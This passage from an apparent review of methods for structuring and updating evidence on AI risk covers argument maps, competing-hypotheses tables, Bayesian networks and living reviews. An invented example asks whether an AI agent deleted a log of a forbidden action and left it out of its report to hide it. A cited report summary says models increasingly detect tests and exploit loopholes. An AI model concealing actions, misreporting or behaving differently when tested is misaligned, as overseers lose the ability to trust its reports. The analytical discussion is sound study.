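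The review covers only higher education, so it excludes the border-wall pilot, and a wider search might find a few more studies of belief. Even for the outcomes that researchers do measure, the quality of the evidence is a problem. Thirty-four of the studies were quasi-experiments, which typically compare existing classes instead of assigning students at random, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. In many of the studies, students made maps to prepare for writing an essay, which is quite different from reading someone else's map.

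### Maps with hundreds of claims

Horn's full map has about 800 claims, and a thorough map of the AI risk debate could easily have as many. The largest map in the Galway experiments had 50. The second experiment allowed readers 15 minutes for 30 claims, and at that pace they would need almost seven hours to read 800. Readers of the 30-claim map scored 45% on the immediate test, and readers of the 50-claim map scored 27%. It is unknown how readers would score on larger maps, but it is hard to believe that they would do better.

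A large map can hide most of its claims until a reader asks for them. In the Delft experiment, 82.5% of the people who saw a summary clicked a button to reveal two more arguments, but they were paid volunteers and the button was right in front of them. Wikipedia's readers, who visit by choice, hardly ever click on a reference. Many visitors will therefore see only the top level of a large map, so that level should contain the claims that the conclusion depends on. Carlsmith's six premises, with a few reasons and objections under each, would come to about 30 boxes, within the range that researchers have tested.

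The full map might still be valuable to a reviewer who keeps it open to look things up. The memory experiments provide little evidence about this, because the researchers took the material away before the test. A more relevant experiment would give some people the map and others an outline or ordinary prose, and leave the material on the screen. Participants would find the claims that the conclusion depends on, then say what follows if one of them is false. The experimenters would also ask everyone for their view of the conclusion before and after. If the true effect on opinion is half the size of the one in the border-wall pilot, they would need about 360 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

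## Experiments with people who build the structure themselves

The participants in Cullen and Sharma's border-wall pilot looked at a map somebody else had drawn. People who break down an argument themselves have to decide what each claim is and where it belongs, which is more work and might teach them more. Researchers have tried this with argument maps, tables of evidence and Bayesian networks, and the results range from large gains to slight harm.

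### Twelve weeks of mapping at Princeton

Between 2013 and 2017, Cullen and colleagues taught argument mapping to 105 first-year students at Princeton, fifteen at a time. In three-hour classes, the students worked in groups of two or three to map passages of professional philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", while three instructors helped them. They spent another five and a half hours a week on problem sets, which they revised after feedback. The instructors rarely explained the readings, so the students had to work out the arguments themselves.

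These students and 56 other first-years answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. On average, the seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, and the others about 0.5 more. That is a standardised difference (d) of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

The figure of 0.71 overstates the benefit a little. It compares the gain with the spread in students' improvements, which is smaller than the spread in their scores. The seminar students also started about 1.5 questions behind, and students with low first scores tended to gain more. After adjusting for this, Cullen and colleagues estimated the seminar's benefit at 1.5 questions, or a bit over a third of a standard deviation of first-test scores. That is still a good result for one course. In earlier research, students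 who took both the LSAT questions and a popular test of critical thinking improved only a third as much on the LSAT questions as on the other test.

A grader marked essays by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a large introductory philosophy course, all on the same readings and topics, without knowing who had written them. Here too the seminar students did better, scoring 0.87 standard deviations higher, but the interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.48, because there were only 15 of them. The gap was largest in how well students understood the arguments. Everyone wrote these essays for a single unit of the course, so we can't tell from them whether the seminar students had improved.

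Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the teaching. Each seminar student did about 100 hours of close reading, and classes had one instructor for every five students. The comparison students took ordinary Princeton courses and had no special training in analysing arguments, with or without diagrams. Assignment wasn't random either. Students applied for the seminar, and many in the comparison group had wanted a place but not got one. A fairer test of the maps would add a group that wrote indented outlines instead, with the same teachers, texts and hours. In 2018 the team was running laboratory experiments that compared diagrams with prose, but these used beginners and short texts.

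### A table of rival explanations

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, is meant to help decide which of several explanations best fits a body of evidence. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised it and called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Intelligence agencies in several countries promote it. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends it for controversial issues where analysts want to leave "an audit trail", which is also the purpose of a claim registry.

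The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. The analyst removes rows that don't help tell the hypotheses apart, adds up only the *inconsistent* ratings for each hypothesis, and ranks the hypotheses from the lowest total to the highest. Finally, the analyst checks whether the answer depends on one or two items, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and names future observations that would change the conclusion.

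Suppose an AI agent deletes a log file during a test, and the testers want to know whether it was tidying up or hiding something. The evidence and numbers are invented. Ratings run from −2 (very inconsistent) to +2 (very consistent), and the last two columns give the chance of seeing each item if that column's hypothesis is true.

| Evidence | Rating: tidying | Rating: hiding | Chance if tidying | Chance if hiding |
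|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file recorded an action the testers had forbidden | 0 | +2 | 30% | 90% |
| The agent left other temporary files alone | 0 | +2 | 30% | 90% |
| Its final report didn't mention the deletion | 0 | +2 | 30% | 90% |
| Its original plan included "clear old logs" | +1 | −1 | 60% | 20% |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **0** | **−1** | | |

By the ACH rule, tidying wins. Bayes' theorem gives the opposite answer. Each of the first three items is three times as likely if the agent was hiding something, and the fourth is three times as likely if it was tidying, so the evidence favours hiding by 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3, or nine to one. If the two explanations were equally likely at the outset, the probability of hiding is now 90%. (This assumes that the four items are independent under each hypothesis.)

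Counting only the points against a hypothesis isn't silly in itself. With logarithms, Bayes' theorem becomes a sum:

log P(H | evidence) = log P(H) + log P(E₁ | H) + … + log P(Eₙ | H) + constant

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every item of evidence counts against every hypothesis to some extent, and the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total penalty. ACH wrongly rounds most of the penalties to zero. It penalizes neither a hypothesis under which an item was 30% likely nor one under which it was 90% likely.

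Another analyst might call 30% "inconsistent" and enter −1 for tidying in the first three rows. Tidying would then score −3 and lose, even though the two analysts agree about every probability. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that ACH never defines consistency. Some analysts may take it to mean how likely the evidence is given the hypothesis, others how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence, and others how well the two seem to match.

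The table also has no place to record how common each explanation was to begin with. If only one deletion in a hundred is an attempt to hide something, evidence favoring that explanation by nine to one raises its probability to just 8%, so the ACH answer would be right, but by luck.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

A randomised trial with fifty British intelligence analysts tested whether this matters in practice. Half did the task just after a course in ACH and had to use the method. The other half did the task before the course and could work however they liked.

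The analysts had to judge which of four tribes in an invented country a man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), how common each of 12 attributes was in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or using social media, and which of these attributes the man had. If the attributes are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

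| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between clues' rated and actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, and it favours ACH. Rating every clue against every tribe apparently helped analysts notice which clues were informative, but it didn't help them get the answer. Analysts without ACH who judged the clues well also gave more accurate probabilities, but among ACH users the two were almost unrelated. This would be expected if the rule for adding up the table doesn't use what analysts learn from filling it in, though nobody had predicted the result and it needs repeating.

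Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored the evidence and answered 25% four times would have been off by 13.5 points on average, and one who copied the tribes' shares of the population would have been off by 9.5. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH users in this trial were less likely than the others to use the population shares, which hurt their accuracy.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined what the same fifty analysts had written while they worked. The ACH group had not followed all the steps. The evidence on whether the method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, was mixed, and there were some signs that it made judgments less consistent. Four-fifths of the analysts without ACH drew up a similar table unprompted, and most of those with ACH departed from the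 rule of counting only inconsistencies. Because the two groups' methods overlapped so much, the trial is a better test of the training course than of the rule.

Adjusting the analysts' answers afterwards with simple arithmetic helped more than the course did. If someone's four probabilities add up to 120%, subtracting five points from each brings them to 100%. Corrections of this kind cut the average error across all fifty analysts from 23 points to 15, and dividing each answer by the total did slightly better, at 13. Averaging the whole group's corrected answers cut the error to 9, and averaging just three people's answers gave most of the benefit.

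Some of that improvement would occur even with random numbers, because correcting and averaging them pushes every answer towards 25%, which is a decent guess here. The average of fifty trained analysts' answers was only about as accurate as the population shares. But averaging steadily improved the ranking of the tribes, which it can't do for random numbers, so the analysts' answers contained some information as well as noise.

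### Vaguer evidence and people with a side

Intelligence analysts seldom get evidence as exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel described the evidence in words. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. In one case, a background check made it "likely" that the suspect was an artist. An informant of unknown reliability agreed, but a "completely reliable" one said he was in a gang.

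Participants had already said what probability they attached to each phrase. Suppose someone answered 75% for "likely", 55% for the doubtful informant and 95% for the reliable one. The odds that the suspect is an artist start at 3 to 1 and rise to about 3.7 to 1 with the first informant. They fall to about 1 to 5 with the second, a probability of 16%. The artist hypothesis also loses in Karvetski and Mandel's sample ACH table for this case, by 4 points to 2.5, so the rule doesn't always mislead.

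This design can show whether people reason consistently with their own numbers, but not whether they are right. ACH gave no advantage on any measure. Both groups gave pairs of probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Once corrected to add up to 100%, their answers were far too close to 50%, differing from it by 13 points on average when their own numbers implied 33. Three of the cases were mirror images of the other three, and ACH users were slightly less consistent between them, with a difference of 22 points against 18 for the other group (borderline significant). They also gave worthless evidence about a third as much influence as perfect evidence. However, their training in ACH was one slide and some instructions along the way.

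ACH might still help against bias, which was Heuer's aim. Another experiment tested the layout alone, using evidence already labelled as consistent or inconsistent with two hypotheses. The 161 participants, staff and students at a British university, saw the evidence as an ACH table, as the same table turned on its side, or as prose. People who counted only supporting evidence would choose the first hypothesis, and people who took account of the evidence against would choose the second. Most participants with the sideways table, which had a row for each hypothesis, chose the second, while most of those with the ACH table or the prose chose the first. The layout did not affect how participants responded to changes in the credibility of the evidence. If the finding holds up, people should read along the row for one hypothesis at a time, which is the reverse of Heuer's instructions.

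In the same research project, 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets worked on similar problems. Two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides without being told to, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Another nine people counted only the evidence against, as ACH recommends, and only three of them changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, though nine people are too few to prove much. The bias that ACH is meant to correct was not very common among people doing this kind of work, at least on a well-defined problem in which they had no stake.

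In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) had 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany play expert witnesses in an ambiguous case of alleged child sexual abuse. A letter told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. This experiment is closer to the AI risk debate than the others are, because people began with a side and there was no correct answer to find.

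Participants hired by the defence picked out more evidence against the allegation than those hired by the victim's lawyer. ACH didn't reduce this gap, which was 0.23 with ACH and 0.14 without on a scale from −1 to +1, a difference that could easily be chance. ACH also had no significant effect on how credible participants found the allegation. The comparison was demanding because German courts already expect experts to consider alternative explanations, and the group without ACH was reminded to do so. Otzipka and Volbert also mention research in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among laypeople but not among experienced participants. The experiment behind that finding had 24 people in four groups, according to Karvetski and Mandel.

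### Teams that built Bayesian networks

The biggest gains come from Bayesian networks, with software to do the arithmetic. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb et al., 2020) tested BARD, a web application that helps small groups build such a network. The research arm of the US intelligence agencies paid for it, hoping to improve on analysts working alone with ordinary office software.

Members of a BARD team list the relevant variables, draw arrows between them, enter the probabilities and try out the result. At each step they must publish their own attempt before seeing anyone else's, so that the first or loudest person doesn't set everyone's answer. Then they discuss and revise. Each member writes a report, and a facilitator picks one or combines several.

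Korb and colleagues randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 teams or to work alone with Google's office software. The participants worked on three problems over five weeks, and markers gave points for correct probabilities and for specific observations, such as noticing that one source was more reliable than another. The advantage in the table is Glass's Δ, which is the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation among people working alone.

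| Problem | Main difficulty | Advantage of BARD teams |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | An introductory exercise | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error | Confirming one cause makes another less likely | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack | Two pieces of evidence may share the same errors | 1.4 |

These are huge effects for research on reasoning. Overall, the teams earned 41% of the available points and the individuals 17%.

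The problem is that the two conditions differed in almost every way. The BARD users worked in groups rather than alone, and their initial training was at least twice as long. Their software gave them a report template with reminders of things to include, some of which earned points. They met online at fixed times, usually with the team member who had scored best on an entry quiz as facilitator. The people working alone did get lessons in pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every problem exactly.

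Group size alone could explain a lot. About five members of each team were active in a typical week. If five people worked separately without special software and submitted the best of their reports, their expected score would be 1.16 standard deviations above the average individual's (assuming normally distributed scores). Real teams can't always tell which report is best, so the true benefit would be smaller, but it could still be a large part of an advantage of 1.4. Korb and colleagues didn't test groups without BARD, though they think it "highly unlikely" that such groups would have beaten BARD teams. They are probably right, but the groups might have come much closer than the individuals did.

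About half the participants dropped out over the five weeks, at similar rates in both conditions. By the third problem, the analysis included 21 teams and 23 individuals. To check whether the markers favoured BARD's format, Korb and colleagues disguised some reports from each condition as reports from the other, and found no effect on the marks.

In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020) removed the group work and tested a single-user version of BARD on 59 people in a laboratory. Two of the three problems were the same as before. Participants with the software got 48% of the points and those without it got 32%, a Δ of 0.85. On the explicit questions about probabilities, where the report template could hardly matter, the scores were 48% and 20%, a Δ of 1.62. So the software and its training together help even without a team. Their separate effects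 are still hard to distinguish, because the software group had three and a half hours of training and the other group had an hour and a half. Participants' groups also depended on the dates they signed up for.

Korb and colleagues take the larger effect for teams as a sign that collaboration helped. The raw scores make this less convincing. Individuals with the software in the laboratory scored higher than teams did online (48% against 41%). The teams' advantage was larger mainly because their comparison group scored 17%, compared with 32% in the laboratory. The laboratory participants could also earn a bonus of up to £250, so they may have tried harder.

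### Given numbers and guessed numbers

In the trial with the four tribes and in all the BARD problems, the text supplied the probabilities, and the correct answer followed from them by Bayes' theorem. BARD applies the theorem automatically, while ACH replaces it with a cruder rule. Software that does the calculation should beat a person with a table of pluses and minuses on problems like these, so the results don't show that networks work better than tables in general.

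Time matters too, although it probably isn't the main reason. Otzipka and Volbert's participants spent about half an hour on the study, while those in the laboratory test of BARD had two and a half hours for each problem and the Princeton students had a semester. But the laboratory participants who worked without BARD had just as long as those who used it, and did much worse. Half of the fifty British analysts had just taken a proper course in ACH, and they were no more accurate than the other half.

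Korb and colleagues compare building a network to using a calculator, which helps people who enter the right numbers. They say the next step is to test problems in which people must estimate the probabilities themselves, as they must for every probability in an argument about AI risk. Building a network would expose the mistake of treating six stages with a common cause as independent, which gave a 1.5% chance instead of 6% in the invented version of Trump's nomination. Carlsmith and Soares could not use a network to settle whether the probability that alignment is hard is 40% or 90%. AMTAIR's networks have the same limitation, since many of their probabilities are a language model's guesses.

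## Living reviews and whether they change conclusions

An argument map or Bayesian network starts to go out of date when the next relevant study appears, which in AI research may be the following week. Medicine has had this problem for decades, and its most thorough answer is the living systematic review. In a systematic review, researchers look for every study on a question using a method they state in advance, and if the review is living, they keep searching after publication and add what they find.

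Researchers have often measured whether updating a review changes its conclusion, but they have hardly studied whether it changes readers' opinions.

### How a living review works

*Living Systematic Reviews* (Elliott, Turner and colleagues, 2014) proposed the format because ordinary reviews were too slow. In research on brain and spinal injuries, the median wait before a new study appeared in a review ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years.

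A living review of a question about AI might work like this (the details are invented):

- Question: Do language models behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them?
- Search: The same search terms in the same databases, on the first of every month.
- Rules for including studies: Only experiments that compare the same model with and without clues that it is in a test.
- Trigger for updating: A new version every six months, or sooner if a study changes the answer.
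- Version history: A dated list of the studies added and of any change in the conclusion.
- Retirement: The authors stop, and announce it on the first page, if their funding ends or a year of searches finds nothing that matters.

Fixing the question and the rules in advance makes it harder for authors to favour studies they like. Elliott and colleagues suggest that how much checking an update needs should depend on what the search finds. If it finds nothing new, the authors just change the date of the last search. If new studies leave the result about the same, an editor can approve the update. The update needs another round of peer review only if the conclusion changes.

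The rule for retiring a living review matters because a neglected review looks the same as a current one. *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, the plan for a survey of such reviews, treats a review as no longer living if its authors say so or publish no update for three times the planned interval. In *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023) advise authors to state the conditions for stopping before they start, and warn that each update will probably bring more records to screen than the last.

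Frequent updates also raise the chance of a false positive. Suppose a drug does nothing, and reviewers test the combined results at the usual 5% level each time new data arrive. The chance of at least one false positive is 5% with a single test, about 14% with a test after each of five equal batches of data, and about 19% with ten batches. Reviewers can reduce this risk by using a stricter threshold for each test, or by starting from a sceptical prior probability so that a few early results don't move the estimate far.

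Elliott, Synnot and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Living systematic review* that keeping a review up to date may be most worthwhile where evidence is uncertain, arrives quickly and could change a decision. Research on AI risk meets all three conditions.

### How soon reviews go out of date

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) estimated how long ordinary reviews stay up to date. For 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, they searched for later evidence important enough to justify an update, such as a main result gaining or losing statistical significance, a change in effect size of at least half, or news of a harm.

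Such evidence appeared for 57 of the reviews, and the median review lasted 5.5 years before it needed updating. But 23% lasted less than two years and 15% less than one. For 7%, the new evidence already existed when the review was published. Slow publication is much of the reason some reviews went out of date so early. Only 4% needed updating within a year of the end of their search, and 11% within two years. The search date is therefore a better guide to a review's age than the publication date.

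Elliott and colleagues cite the study by Shojania and colleagues as showing that, after two years, 23% of reviews lack evidence that would "substantively change conclusions". That is a little stronger than the original finding. An effect can shrink by half without changing medical advice, and Shojania's team made its judgments without experts on each subject.

Conclusions change less often in practice than these figures suggest. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 reviews published in 2010 by Cochrane, an international network that produces medical reviews. By June 2017, authors had updated 293 of them. Of these updated reviews, 204 combined trials to estimate a main outcome, and 111 of the 204 added no new trials to that estimate. Only 8 of the 204, about 4%, came to a different conclusion. The other updates reassured readers that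 someone had checked for new evidence, but that is a small benefit for so much work.

### Cochrane's covid reviews

The covid pandemic was a good test of the living format because the question was urgent and new trials appeared constantly. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, checked what had happened to Cochrane's 25 living reviews by June 2023.

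| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Never updated | 13 |
| Updated, and the conclusion changed | 6 |
| Updated, and the conclusion stayed the same | 2 |
| Updated, with no statement either way | 4 |

Half of the updated reviews changed their conclusions, compared with 4% in the earlier Cochrane sample. One would expect a higher figure for covid because the evidence was new and thin. But some authors had promised to publish an update only when the conclusion changed, which would push the figure up even if new evidence rarely changed conclusions. So one shouldn't expect half of all living reviews to change their conclusions when updated.

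De Silva and colleagues took 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still labelled living and compared the trials in each with a list kept for Australia's covid guidelines. The reviews had dealt with 118 relevant trials and listed another four as awaiting assessment, but had missed 119. Their searches had overlooked only one of these. The rest came out after the latest version of the review was submitted, 49 before it was published and 69 afterwards, and the reviews had not been updated to include them.

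De Silva and colleagues interviewed six authors, who blamed lost funding, the return to their normal jobs and the large number of weak studies. Editors were also slow. Within three months of submission, Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021, but none of the 13 submitted later. Most of the authors thought their conclusions were still right, and they may have been, but nobody added the 119 trials to check. One author said the review needed no more updates but had no way to show it, so "nobody knows what we are thinking". Twenty of the reviews still carried the "living" label, and seven of those had gone more than a year without an update.

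De Silva and colleagues cite two larger surveys of living reviews in which even smaller shares had been updated, about a quarter in one and 38% in the other. Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues (2026) report in *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* that 42% of living reviews with an update schedule had gone more than three times their planned interval without an update.

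Living guidelines, which turn reviews into advice, have sometimes reversed their recommendations. In September 2021 and January 2022 the World Health Organization recommended two antibody treatments for some covid patients. In September 2022 it strongly advised against both, because laboratory tests suggested that they would not work on newer variants of the virus. The original trials were not wrong, but they had tested the drugs on earlier variants that were no longer common.

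Much AI research will go out of date in the same way. Betley and colleagues' experiment will always be good evidence about GPT-4o, but it is becoming weaker evidence about the models people use. A review that only adds new studies could mislead, because its many old results would outweigh the few on current models. Its authors would also need a rule for giving less weight to results on models that people have stopped using.

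### Whether readers change their minds

A revised conclusion has no effect on people who never see it. One of the covid authors said their reviews were used most in their own country because they were linked to its national guidelines. Another said that some policymakers didn't know about their team's work, and that people treated the reviews as "just another study" rather than as the latest summary of the evidence.

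The best experiment on research and policy comes from Brazil, where Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021, *How Research Affects Policy*) worked with officials from 2,150 municipalities. In one part, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, valued large studies more than small ones, and changed their beliefs when they heard the results. In another part, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which raised the chance that their municipalities sent such letters by 10 percentage points.

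That is a big effect for a short presentation, but the policy was cheap, simple and uncontroversial. A mayor who hears that reminder letters work can send some, but there is no equally obvious response for a minister who hears that AI models can recognise tests.

Vivalt and Coville's *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* reports experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers, many of them at World Bank workshops. Participants responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news, and they gave too little weight to how uncertain the results were. If readers of living reviews do the same, an update that weakens an earlier finding will change fewer minds than the original did. An update that doubles the uncertainty without changing the estimate may have almost no effect.

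Neither experiment tested a living review. In both, the findings were new to the people who received them, whereas readers of an update may already have formed an opinion from the previous version. A test could give officials one version of a review and ask for their views. Months later, the researchers would send the new version to a random third of them, a short note on what had changed to another third, and nothing to the rest, then ask everyone again. This would show whether updates change officials' views, and whether a short note works as well as the full new version.

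### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to a living review of AI risk. Governments set it up after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025. By October the team had decided that annual publication was too slow, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced a shorter update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. *First key update* (2025) covered what AI could do, and *Second key update* (2025), six weeks later, covered safeguards and risk management. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

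The writers cite their sources by number and use an asterisk to mark documents from AI companies and preprints written largely by company staff. The asterisk is useful because companies run so many of the tests. However, the citations usually refer to a whole document, without a page or quotation, and the executive summary has no citations. A reader who doubts a sentence in the summary has to find the matching passage in a chapter before looking for the source, much as the Dutch auditors did with the IPCC's conclusions.

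Several findings changed between the editions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. Gains increasingly came from work on models after their initial training, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from making models larger. The most important change for arguments about risk is that models had become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes. The report therefore concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder and that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

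The conclusion about loss of control barely changed between the two editions. Both judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause it but were making progress towards them. However, the evidence behind that conclusion had become less reassuring, which someone who read only the conclusion would have missed.

The report's scope changes between editions, whereas a proper living review keeps its question fixed. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on the newest risks, and says so clearly. Still, a reader comparing the two could mistake an omission for a change in conclusions, and someone who wants the latest on copyright has to use the older edition or another source.

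The report's contributors are one of its strengths. The writing group includes Hadshar and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is sceptical of predictions that superintelligence will soon remake society. This makes the report close to the joint review by believers and sceptics that the field has lacked, although contributors don't have to agree with every sentence. More than 30 countries and international organisations also nominated experts to advise on it.

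The large number of nominations shows that governments are interested in the report, but not that it has changed what any of them believe. Nobody seems to have asked officials for their views before and after reading it. Its main message has at least reached other institutions. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel released its own preliminary assessment, which warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". But Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so its agreement with the report is not independent confirmation.

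### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that other people have described. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It sorts the risks by cause (a person or an AI, on purpose or not, before or after release) and into 24 kinds of harm, from privacy breaches to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

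The MIT AI Risk Initiative's database has better links to its sources than the International AI Safety Report. According to *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, each entry gives the original document's title and authors, along with quotations and page numbers. A reader can check in a minute whether a paper really describes a certain risk. But an entry shows only that someone has named the risk, not how likely or severe it is or what evidence supports it, so a well-tested danger and a speculative one can have the same kind of entry.

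MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists the versions so far.

| Version | Date | Documents added | Risks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | about 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | about 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | about 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | about 200 |

The last column adds up to about 1,870, more than the paper's 1,725. The team may have rounded up or removed some entries, but the list doesn't explain the difference. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), the team planned an update for every quarter of 2025, but it completed only two. That is still a better record than most of the covid reviews have. The team has also promised to say on its website if the repository becomes a static archive, which few living review teams do.

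One finding did change. In 2024 MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced that even the most thorough list of AI risks left out about 30% of those in the repository. In the revised paper, the most thorough list covers 20 of the 24 kinds of harm, missing 17%, while the average list covers only eight. The most thorough list seems to be more complete than before, though the two percentages may not use exactly the same measure.

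The repository is also less systematic than it was at the start. The team ran its database search once, on 4 April 2024, and since then has relied on suggestions from experts and the public. It accepted 22 of 44 suggested documents between May 2024 and March 2025, and 9 of 78 over the rest of 2025. An important document will stay out if nobody suggests it, and suggestions probably come mostly from people who already know the project.

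All the evidence of influence here concerns use. MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 360 citations, including in both editions of the International AI Safety Report, and more than 370,000 website users. Credo AI, a company that sells tools for managing AI, built its own list of risks partly from the repository. A company that finds a risk there and adds it to its plans has changed its behaviour, which is a form of influence. But these figures come from the project itself, and they don't show how often that happens or whether anyone came to think AI more or less dangerous.

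### The cost of keeping up

A single author can update a review much faster than a committee. One example is *New Things Under the Sun*, the economist Matt Clancy's collection of articles about research on science and innovation. Each article usually argues for one claim and explains the studies behind it, and Clancy revises it when new studies appear. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funded the MIT repository, has paid other researchers to write similar reviews.

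Clancy doesn't have to wait for editors or find a team willing to start again, and readers get an explanation of how the studies fit together, which they can't get from a database. But one person chooses the studies, relying on their own reading and judgment. No second reader screens them, and the whole review stops if the author loses interest. Authors writing about AI risk often begin with a strong view, so it would help to have two such reviews by people who disagree.

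How much upkeep a review needs depends on how quickly its claims go out of date. If new evidence overtakes claims at a steady rate, and overtakes half of them within m months, then the chance that a particular claim is out of date after t months is

1 − 2^(−t/m)

Shojania and colleagues found 5.5 years, so m is 66 months. The covid reviews took about five months from search to publication, and in that time a typical medical claim would have a 5% chance of going out of date. If m were six months, which is only a guess for claims about what AI can do, the chance would be 44% at publication and 75% a year after the search. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers evidence from before December 2025, so its evidence on half-hour programming tasks was a year old by December 2026. By then, leading agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or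 more.

Some claims need attention less often. In Hadshar's review, for example, the conceptual arguments have held up much better than the experiments. Teams maintaining a living review could save a good deal of work by setting early review dates, as in a claim registry, for claims about current models and much later ones for the rest. Natarajan and colleagues report that the workload of living reviews has ranged from five minutes to 32 hours a month, so the choice of question and search greatly affects the work required.

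In 2014 Elliott and colleagues reported that machine learning could cut the manual screening of titles and abstracts by up to half for a new review and by more than 90% for an update. Slattery and colleagues used such a program to rank 17,288 records, and stopped after screening 7,945. The main risk is that the program ranks an important paper too low. This happened with one of four key papers that the team knew the search ought to find. The program ranked it several thousand places too low, while a second program put it among the first two records. The team noticed the problem because it already knew the paper, and would have had no such warning about an unfamiliar one.

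In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) used language models to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews of medical research in two days. With the extra studies, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

Living reviews are harder to do for AI risk than for medicine, because medical reviews mostly combine similar measurements from similar trials, while a review of AI risk has to judge whether an experiment on one model supports a general claim about future ones. Cooper and colleagues found that models were still worse than experts at judging arguments, though they were improving quickly.

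The International AI Safety Report offers a simple way to measure this. Researchers could give a model the January 2025 edition and the studies published over the next ten months or so, ask it which conclusions should change, and compare its answer with the February 2026 edition. The model's training would have to have ended before the 2026 edition came out, since a newer model might reproduce that edition from its training data.

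## Studies of belief change about AI risk

A few researchers have tested whether arguments change people's minds about AI risk. They asked participants how likely a catastrophe was, took them through the arguments, and asked again. In the longest of these studies, participants had weeks or months to argue, and most ended with estimates close to their original ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether living reviews change readers' minds about AI risk.

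### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages and had incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that helped others do so. No one can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so some bonuses depended on predicting other participants' answers.

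According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risks, so the disagreement was probably about more than AI.

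Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money offered for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will prove them wrong for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first point is weak, because someone who expects the danger to come from much more capable systems would also make ordinary short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones.

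A simpler explanation is that people didn't argue much. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post about superforecasters, recalled that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup. Another remembered being on a team of about a dozen people, mostly anonymous usernames, and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten the question. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The accounts of the discussions are a few people's memories, but they make the tournament a poor test of what careful argument can do.

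### Eight weeks with the other side

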